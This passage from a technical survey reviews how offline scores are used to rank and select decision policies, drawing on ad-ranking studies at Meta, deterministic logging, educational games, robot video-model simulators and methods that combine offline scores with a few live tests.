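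Both studies knew the probability of each logged action, which many services cannot record. At Meta, an advertisement chosen by the ranking model still has to pass through auctions, filters and business rules before a user sees it. *Beyond IPS*, from October 2026, therefore estimates weights without these probabilities:

1. Run every candidate on the logged visits to see which advertisements it would choose.
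2. Train a classifier to identify which policy produced a given pairing of user and advertisement.
3. Use the classifier's probabilities to estimate how much more often the candidates would produce each logged pairing than the current policy did.
4. Train one reward model for all the candidates, giving more weight to the pairings that they would produce more often.
5. Predict the clicks on each candidate's choices and average them.

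A doubly robust version then corrects the predictions using the logged clicks.

The researchers tested the scores on five new policies that had each served a share of live traffic, and took the observed click rates as the true values. The table shows averages over 50 random samples of the data. Choosing at random would find the best policy 20 per cent of the time.

| Score | Picks the best policy | Regret in click rate | Average error in value |
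|---|---|---|---|
| IS with estimated weights | 24% | 0.0081 | 4.1% |
| Reward model | 36% | 0.0027 | 14.1% |
| Reweighted reward model | 40% | 0.0024 | 11.6% |
| Doubly robust | 38% | 0.0023 | 1.9% |
| Doubly robust, reweighted | 44% | 0.0023 | 2.0% |

Importance sampling estimated the policies' values far more accurately than either reward model, but choosing policies by its estimates lost about three times as many clicks. This was probably because the reward models' errors were similar for all the policies.

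The low rates of picking the best policy are less concerning given how close the candidates were. The reweighted reward model put the top two only 0.15 per cent apart on average, and their order reversed in 24 of the 50 samples. Detecting a difference that small reliably in a live test would also take about 700 million views per policy if one view in a hundred leads to a click. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) uses importance weights to make live tests of similar policies more precise, because users in either group then provide evidence about both.

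All 50 samples contained the same five policies, so they amount to one test of policy selection and give little basis for ranking the four better scores. *Beyond IPS* also includes a simulation with exact true values, where the reweighted doubly robust score found the best policy in 90 to 99 per cent of trials, depending on coverage. The simulated candidates' values differed by at least 5 per cent of the current policy's value. Much of the gap between 44 per cent on real traffic and at least 90 per cent in simulation may come from the real candidates being closer in value, though real traffic may also have been harder to model.

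*Beyond IPS* proposes a rule for deciding when to skip the live test, based on the share of a candidate's choices that are rare in the log. Even with unlimited data, the rule's guarantee allows a loss of up to twice the largest such share. In the simulation's best-covered setting, the average share was about 12 per cent, so the guarantee would allow a loss of at least 0.24 in click rate. Losses in production were below 0.01, so a company that wanted a useful guarantee would almost always have to run the live test.

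### Logs that always show the same thing

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, March 2026) examines services that always show the same ranking in the same context. Large companies often work this way because random choices are inefficient and risky. Importance sampling then has no data on the other rankings a new policy might show, so it counts them as zero. If the new policy shows the logged ranking with probability 0.1, that ranking gets a weight of 0.1. If every ranking is worth 1, the new policy is therefore estimated at 0.1, although its true value is 1, the same as the current policy's.

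In their simulation, the new policy was always better than the current one. Three standard versions of IS never picked it in 100 trials, and increasing the log from 500 to 4,000 records made no difference. They did worse than guessing because their errors always favored the current policy. The same scores would have led to the right choice every time if the new policy had been worse. This is an extreme form of the bias that Gilotte and colleagues found in capped scores.

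Tanaka and colleagues use the randomness in users' behaviour instead. Users don't always click the top item, so even a log with a fixed ranking contains clicks on many items. Their method weights each click by the probability of a click on that item under the new policy, divided by its probability under the current one. In their example, an item in third place has a 20 per cent chance of a click. The new policy usually places it higher, which raises the chance to 48 per cent, so each logged click on it counts 2.4 times. The method assumes that what happens after a click, such as a purchase, doesn't depend on the other items shown. It also needs a model of how position affects clicks, and a log with fixed rankings may provide little evidence about that.

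The new method chose the better policy more often than the standard methods at every log size. However, all the evidence on selection comes from simulated users. A second experiment uses real ratings from the video service Kuaishou, but it simulates the clicks and measures only the error in estimated value.

### Data from randomised trials

Li's August 2026 benchmark on deciding whom to treat under a fixed budget falls between simulation and live testing. Two of its five main datasets use simulated outcomes, so their true values are known exactly. The other three contain real outcomes from two marketing trials and a job-training trial. All the logs are artificial. For the trials, Li built them by discarding some participants so that the remaining data looked as if a particular policy had chosen who received the treatment.

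The more accurate estimator varied by dataset. On the datasets with exact values, the typical error was about 3 per cent of the true value for a reward model and 6 per cent for importance sampling. On the trial data, both were close to 4 per cent. Li tested the earlier explanation for the trial results, that the reference values and the scores came from the same participants, by calculating the reference values from separate participants. The reward model then had the lowest error on all three trials, whereas it had been best on none with shared participants. Measured errors also rose by 48 to 114 per cent, which suggests that much of the measured error came from noise in the reference values.

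Another test used records of 11,400 pairs of twins, where each pair provides a real outcome for both options. The reward model's error was one fifth that of importance sampling. This supports the results on simulated outcomes, although the log was still artificial.

In the benchmark, IS with exact logging probabilities was wrong by more than 10 per cent in about 6 per cent of configurations. When the probabilities were estimated from the data, as a company that doesn't know them would have to do, this rose to between 37 and 63 per cent, while doubly robust scores hardly changed. Hanna and colleagues found that estimating the probabilities can improve IS when the model of the logging policy is good, but the policy in this benchmark was hard to learn. Li notes that a simpler real policy would be easier to estimate.

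Importance sampling also tended to pick the candidate that was easiest to evaluate from the log. It picked that candidate about 1.8 times as often as the candidate was truly the best, and up to 2.8 times as often when the candidates were more competitive.

### Policies that keep learning

If a deployed policy keeps learning from its users, its offline score describes only its starting point. Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, studied such policies at a research institute of the Brazilian bank Itaú. They scored four learning policies and several fixed ones on simulated A/B tests, then ran them in a simulator with the same reward probabilities rather than on real customers.

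Where the best action depended on the context, the offline scores correctly put the learning policies well above the fixed ones. The order among the learning policies was less dependable. In one setting, a learning policy earned 0.72 per decision while a policy that always knew the better action earned 0.68. Only chance could produce that result, so the simulations were too short to establish a precise order. Alves and colleagues recommend using offline scores for broad comparisons. They describe their simulator as a best case because nothing changed between logging and deployment.

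### Classrooms

The best-known success in education is *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2014), which studied *Refraction*, a game that teaches fractions. A policy in this setting decides which level a student plays next. The candidate policies described students in very different ways, which makes scores from a model of the student hard to compare. Importance sampling avoids this problem because it needs only the probability that each candidate would have taken the logged actions.

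The researchers then deployed the highest-scoring policies to 2,000 students. The learned adaptive policy did significantly better than both a random policy and one designed by an expert, and raised the study's measure of achievement by 32 per cent. This is strong evidence that offline selection found a policy worth using. We can't conclude much about the rest of the ranking, because the low-scoring candidates were never tested on students and one of them might have done just as well.

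Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill had a less encouraging result in 2017 with a computer tutor that also teaches fractions. A model fitted to data from earlier students predicted that a new adaptive policy would teach more than the existing alternative, but a trial found no significant difference. They concluded that an analyst should evaluate teaching policies under several models of how students learn, and be wary of a policy that does best under only one. This protects against relying on a single bad model, but not against a mistake that all the models share, such as ignoring boredom.

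The two studies differed in their students, lessons and candidate policies as well as in the kind of score they used, so one success and one failure are not enough to show that importance sampling is better than a student model for choosing teaching policies. In education, importance sampling is also unfair to policies that keep students working longer.

### Robots

Robot policies are easier to test live than medical ones, but each attempt takes time and someone usually has to reset the objects. In 2019, Irpan and colleagues tested off-policy classification on 15 policies that grasped objects using camera images. Many had learned in simulation, where a high success rate doesn't guarantee success on a real robot. The method scored the policies using logged grasps by real robots, and its ranking agreed with real success rates better than a ranking based on temporal-difference error.

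Since 2025, several groups have ranked robot policies inside video models. Such a model receives a camera image and the robot's next actions and generates the images that should follow. The policy reacts to these images as if they came from a camera, and a person or another AI model judges whether it completed the task. This is model-based evaluation with images as the states. Quevedo and colleagues (2025) built WorldGym, which starts from real camera images and uses a vision-language model as the judge. They report that success rates in the video model correlated strongly with real ones and largely preserved the order of the policies.

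Google DeepMind reported a larger check in December 2025. It compared eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, using a simulator based on its Veo video model and more than 1,600 attempts on real robots. It found that the simulator predicted which versions would do better, including in some unfamiliar situations. Each version had about 200 real attempts on average, so if two versions each succeed about half the time, a gap of less than about ten percentage points could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore better at confirming large differences than small ones.

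Like other learned simulators, a video model can make policies look more similar than they are. For example, if most of its training videos show successful attempts, it may generate a successful grasp where a real gripper would miss. Such errors could raise the estimated scores of weak policies the most.

### Gaps in the published record

These studies cover few policies. Spotify's comparison had 12 candidates, Meta's had five, and Mandel and colleagues tested only the highest-scoring policies. There were 39 tests at Criteo, but each involved only one new policy.

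Weak candidates are also largely missing, because companies screen policies offline before running them. Gruson and colleagues describe a pipeline that can score about 200 ideas a week but test only five live. If the true values and the errors in the scores are normally distributed with the same spread, the correlation between scores and true values is 0.71 across all the candidates but only about 0.32 among the top 2.5 per cent of scorers. A study of deployed policies could therefore make a useful score look poor. Screening also hides false negatives, since the rate that Gilotte and colleagues measured can only include good policies that somebody ran despite their low scores.

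Publication bias probably makes offline rankings look more accurate than they are. Employees of Criteo, Spotify and Meta wrote the three reports of A/B tests. In the Criteo and Meta reports, the researchers' own method found the best policies or missed the fewest improvements. A company that finds its offline scores useless has little reason to say so publicly, and outsiders cannot repeat an analysis of private logs. Doroudi and colleagues, unusually, published a disappointing trial result.

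The comparisons at Criteo and Meta used logs and live results from the same A/B tests, so both reflected the same users and season. An operator normally has to score policies on an older log. By the time a policy goes live, prices and tastes may have changed, and the service may offer items that did not exist when the data were logged. London and Joachims analyse the case of new items in *Offline Policy Evaluation with New Arms*, using reward models that generalise from older items. They show that the model's prediction error on the new policy's choices limits the bias of the estimated value. However, that error can't be measured for the new items, because the log contains no rewards for them.

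## Adding a small number of live tests

Many operators can test a few policies live before choosing one. For example, a bus company can try a policy for a morning, and a robotics laboratory can use one to stack blocks with a robot for an hour. Kiyohara and colleagues consider offline scores too biased and noisy to be the only basis for choosing the final policy. They describe a workflow in which operators use the scores to screen out harmful policies and make a shortlist, then run A/B tests to choose from it.

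### How many policies, and how many episodes each

An operator with a fixed number of test episodes has to decide how to divide them among policies. Suppose the true values of 60 candidates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, and returns from single episodes have a standard deviation of 30 around each policy's true value. The operator runs 60 episodes, divided equally among some randomly chosen candidates, and deploys the one with the highest average return. The table shows how much better the deployed policy is expected to be than the average candidate.

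| Policies tested | Episodes each | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 12 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 6 | 9.7 |
| 20 | 3 | 9.3 |
| 60 | 1 | 7.3 |

Testing two policies leaves most of the good ones untried, and testing all 60 once makes the result depend mostly on luck. Deploying the top scorer from an offline score whose correlation with true value is only 0.5 gains 11.6 on average, more than any of these plans. If the operator instead uses the score to pick ten policies and runs each for six episodes, the expected gain rises to about 15, because the shortlisted policies are about 7 better than average before testing starts.

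Jackson and colleagues measure the testing budget in episodes because single episodes are noisy. To compare training algorithms, they train 20 policies with each, run every policy many times and record the returns. They then simulate an operator who receives eight of the policies and tests one episode at a time, favouring policies with high average returns or few tests so far. After each test they note the true value of the policy that looks best, and average these values over 500 simulations.

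More testing sometimes made the choice worse. On one log for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, some policies had mediocre averages but occasionally scored higher than the better policies ever did. Jackson and colleagues call these distractor policies. The simulated operator became more likely to prefer one while trying each policy for the first time.

A small example shows why. Four good policies always earn 80, while four distractors earn 100 with probability 0.3 and 50 otherwise, so their true value is 65. An operator who tests one policy at random and deploys it gets 72.5 on average. An operator who tests all eight once and deploys the top scorer gets 68.6 on average, because at least one distractor earns 100 about 76 per cent of the time. With 20 episodes for each policy, the chance that any distractor scores as well as the good policies falls to about 2 per cent, but that takes 160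 episodes.

### Expected online performance

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov measure the budget by the number of policies tested, and assume that the operator can measure each one's value accurately. In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, they define **expected online performance** as the average value of the best of b policies chosen at random:

θ_b = E[max(J₁, …, J_b)]

A researcher who has trained N policies and measured all their values can estimate this for every b without further experiments. Sort the values from lowest, J₍₁₎, to highest, J₍N₎. If no two are equal, a randomly drawn policy is no better than the i-th with probability i/N, so the best of b draws is no better than the i-th with probability (i/N)ᵇ. The chance that the i-th policy is itself the best one drawn is the difference between two such terms, which gives

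θ̂_b = Σᵢ J₍ᵢ₎ × [(i/N)ᵇ − ((i − 1)/N)ᵇ]

For the six policies A to F, worth 100, 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20, the estimate is 50 for one test, 63.9 for two and 72.2 for three. The formula allows the same policy to be drawn twice because it treats the six as a sample of what the training method could produce. If the operator has only these six and never tests the same one twice, the estimates are 50, 66.7 and 77.5.

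The table applies the idea to published results for Hopper. BREMEN trains policies in a learned simulator, and the other three algorithms learn directly from the log.

| Algorithm | Policies trained | 1 test | 2 tests | 3 tests | 4 tests | 8 tests | All tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 3 | 1,794 | 2,057 | 2,179 | – | – | 2,179 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 30 | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,072 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
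| CRR | 12 | 1,013 | 1,339 | 1,477 | 1,545 | 1,636 | 1,668 |
| BREMEN | 12 | 883 | 1,148 | 1,318 | 1,439 | 1,691 | 1,795 |

An operator who can test no more than four policies would do slightly better with behaviour cloning than with conservative Q-learning, even though conservative Q-learning looks far better in the last column, the figure most papers report. The order of CRR and BREMEN also reverses between four tests and eight.

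Part of the difference in the last column arises because the search gave conservative Q-learning 30 attempts and behaviour cloning three. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov therefore ran their own comparison, giving each method the same number of attempts, on simulated share trading, energy management and industrial control. Behaviour cloning was again competitive when only a few live tests were allowed.

The formula works only if the operator picks policies at random. If the operator uses an offline score instead, a researcher has to measure performance by repeating the whole search several times, picking the top b scorers each time and averaging the results. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov did this for several scores and found that which score worked best depended on the budget. Ranking policies by how closely their actions matched the logged ones often worked reasonably well on the energy and industrial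 tasks, although that score does not estimate value.

### Choosing each test from the results so far

An operator who fixes the shortlist in advance may keep testing policies that have already done badly. In *Active Offline Policy Selection*, Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues at DeepMind choose one test at a time:

1. Score every candidate with fitted Q-evaluation (FQE).
2. Ask every candidate what it would do in 1,000 logged states, and measure the average distance d between each pair's actions.
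3. Build a Gaussian process, a model in which the candidates' unknown values jointly follow a normal distribution. The correlation between two values is exp(−d/l), where l is a scale fitted to the data, so policies that act alike have similar predicted values.
4. Treat each FQE score as one noisy measurement of a policy's value, and update all the predictions.
5. Run the policy with the highest upper bound, which is its predicted value plus five standard deviations, for one episode.
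6. Add the return as another noisy measurement, refit the model and go back to step 5.
7. When the budget runs out, choose the policy with the highest predicted value.

Suppose policies X, Y and Z each have a predicted value of 50 with a standard deviation of 10. X and Y act alike, so their values have a correlation of 0.8, while Z's value is uncorrelated with either. X then earns 70 in an episode whose noise has a standard deviation of 10. The prediction for X rises to 60, and the prediction for Y rises to 58 even though Y has not been run. The upper bounds are now about 95 for X, 99 for Y and 100 for Z. Z has the highest bound because its value is the most uncertain, so it is tested next.

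Konyushkova and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, four simulated robot-arm tasks and three Atari games. They ran 100 trials per task, each with 50 candidates on the control tasks and 200 on the others. Averaged over each group of tasks, regret fell below that of FQE's top scorer after a few episodes, and on the robot-arm tasks it fell by more than half within 100 episodes. The method did at least as well as both FQE and equal live testing on all the control tasks and games. On two of the robot-arm tasks it only approached FQE, whose choice there was already almost perfect.

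Dividing live episodes equally among the policies did worse than FQE alone at the budgets tested. With 200 candidates, even 200 episodes give only one noisy result per policy. The active method depends less on the number of candidates because each episode also gives information about similar policies. Increasing the candidates from 25 to 200 barely affected its regret on the robot-arm tasks but greatly increased the regret of equal testing.

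The method also ran bad policies much less often. The table shows the share of tests that ran a policy from the worst tenth of the candidates. All three methods used FQE scores.

| Method | Control tasks | Robot arm | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal testing | 12% | 10.6% | 10.5% |
| Upper bounds, without similarity | 7.7% | 5.4% | 9% |
| Upper bounds, with similarity | 1.3% | 0.17% | 1.4% |

The full method ran the worst policy in 0.14 per cent of tests on the control tasks and about 0.01 per cent on the others, even though its rule doesn't aim to avoid bad policies. Konyushkova and colleagues suggest that this is because the method uses the similarity between policies, so one failure lowers the predictions for every policy that behaves the same way.

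The offline scores have to be reasonably good to help the active method. When they came from importance sampling or a DICE method, the active method still improved on them, but after 50 episodes it could do worse than a version that ignored them. *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (2025) proves more generally that, unless the operator knows a limit on the bias in the offline data, any adaptive method that uses the data may need more live tests on some problems than the best method that uses none.

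In an experiment with a real robot arm that stacks objects, FQE's scores for 36 policies already had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured returns, so there was little regret left to remove. The active method reduced it further within 200 tests. Each test consisted of one attempt with each of five groups of objects, so 200 tests would take 1,000 attempts on the robot.

### Testing and training at the same time

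If a policy can keep learning from live data, the best choice may be one that starts badly but improves quickly. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets* (Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides live running between testing policies and fine-tuning them, which means training them further. The experiments used four simulated walking robots with four logs each, and 16 candidates were trained on each log using four algorithms and four combinations of settings.

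Their method starts with the candidate that FQE ranks first. It trains that policy for 10,000 live steps, tests it for another 10,000 and forecasts its later values from

vₜ = β₀ + β₁vₜ₋₁ + β₂vₜ₋₂ + noise

where vₜ is the measured value after round t, and the noise is larger after a surprising result. It simulates 100 possible futures and takes the 95th percentile at each later round. The highest of these percentiles is the policy's upper bound. The next round goes to the policy with the highest bound, and candidates that have not yet run all start with the behaviour policy's estimated value and wait in FQE's order.

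The table shows average scores over the 16 logs. A score of 0 is the value of a random policy, and 100 is the best value any candidate could reach when fine-tuned within the budget. FQE's untuned pick uses no live steps. The best untuned candidate is a reference point that an operator could not identify in advance.

| Method | 160,000 live steps | 320,000 live steps |
|---|---|---|
| FQE's pick, untuned | 31.0 | 29.4 |
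| Best candidate, untuned | 79.0 | 75.3 |
| Equal live testing, no tuning | 78.5 | 75.1 |
| FQE's pick, fine-tuned | 36.7 | 55.0 |
| Adaptive method | 85.0 | 82.6 |

The untuned scores fall with the larger budget only because the best reachable value rises.

Most of the improvement over FQE's pick came from testing. With 160,000 steps, testing the candidates equally gives each at least ten episodes, which was enough to find a policy almost as good as the best untuned one. Fine-tuning FQE's pick for the same number of steps recovered little of the loss from choosing badly, and sometimes made the policy worse. On one log for a two-legged robot, it lowered the policy's score from 22.7 to 6.1.

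The adaptive method beat equal testing by 6.5 points on average, but more than half of that lead comes from one Hopper log of random actions, where the best untuned candidate scored 3.8 and the adaptive method reached 62.1. On the two-legged robot, the two methods were less than a point apart on average.

It is also unclear how much FQE's ranking contributed. Each round takes 20,000 steps, so the smaller budget allows eight rounds and at least half of the candidates never run. The ranking therefore largely determined which policies were run. But Bozkurt and colleagues did not try the method with a random starting order or report how well a randomly chosen candidate would have scored.

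The July 2026 follow-up, *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, drops offline scores because their accuracy "can be quite limited". Its method first trains and tests every candidate for one short round. It then fits a straight line to each policy's recent results, extends the line a few rounds ahead and estimates the forecast's standard error. The next round goes to the policy whose forecast is the fewest standard errors below the best value found so far. If that value is 100, a policy with a forecast of 90 and a standard error of 5 is two standard errors below it. A policy with a forecast of 70 and a standard error of 20 is 1.5 below, so it runs next.

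The follow-up covers 23 logs, including some from mazes and simpler control tasks, and allows a million live steps. On a similar scale, the active method averaged 82.3. Fine-tuning one random candidate scored 64.3, dividing the steps equally among all 16 scored 63.1, and the best untuned candidate scored 28.6. With 750,000 steps, the active method's average fell to 76.6, and on a few logs it did worse than fine-tuning one random candidate. It worked least well on a swimming robot and a four-legged one, whose policies often showed no progress for many rounds, so the method could use all its steps searching for one that would improve.

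These results provide little evidence about offline ranking, because the comparison includes no policy chosen by an offline score. The budget of a million steps is also large, equal to the largest logs in the study and ten times the size of the smallest. An operator who can collect that much live data needs an offline ranking much less than one who can run only a hundred episodes.

### When live tests are too costly or dangerous

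Live testing doesn't solve the problem when outcomes are rare, slow or irreversible. If a hospital needs about 6,000 patients per group to detect a small fall in deaths, a trial of five shortlisted policies would need about 30,000 patients, far more than the hospital logs used to train such policies contain. Adaptive testing is also slow if each result takes months, because the next choice has to wait for it.

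Konyushkova and colleagues assume that a controller stops the robot when a policy does something unsafe, which gives that policy a low return and discourages further tests. This is reasonable for a robot arm, but no controller can undo a wrong dose or a mistaken payment. Their rule also favours uncertain policies. In the example above, it chose Z because its value might have been as high as 100, but the same calculation gives a low end of 0. They suggest methods that search only within safety constraints. For example, if the operator required the prediction minus two standard deviations to be at least 40, X and Y would qualify, at about 46 and 42, but Z would not, at 30.

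When live tests are dangerous, every policy on the shortlist must be acceptable to run. This is a stricter standard than low regret@k, which requires only one good policy among the k. If each of five shortlisted policies has an independent 5 per cent chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 23 per cent. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, each policy's risk must be no more than about 1 per cent. A scoring method can have low regret and still shortlist poor policies. On the hill-climbing task of Kiyohara and colleagues, the DICE method with the lowest regret was among the worst at keeping poor policies off shortlists of more than three.

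The size of the errors also matters again, even when all the candidates share them. Suppose the current policy is worth 50 and three candidates are worth 30, 35 and 40. If an offline method scores the candidates 60, 65 and 70, it ranks them perfectly, but all three look like improvements and testing any of them would do harm. The operator needs a trustworthy lower bound on the difference in value between each candidate and the current policy. The value of the current policy can be calculated directly from the log, but a useful bound for a candidate requires a log that covers its actions well and has no serious confounding. Policies that meet this standard will therefore tend to be close to current practice, and a hospital whose records omit the reasons for treatment may be unable to certify any policy that differs from what it already does.
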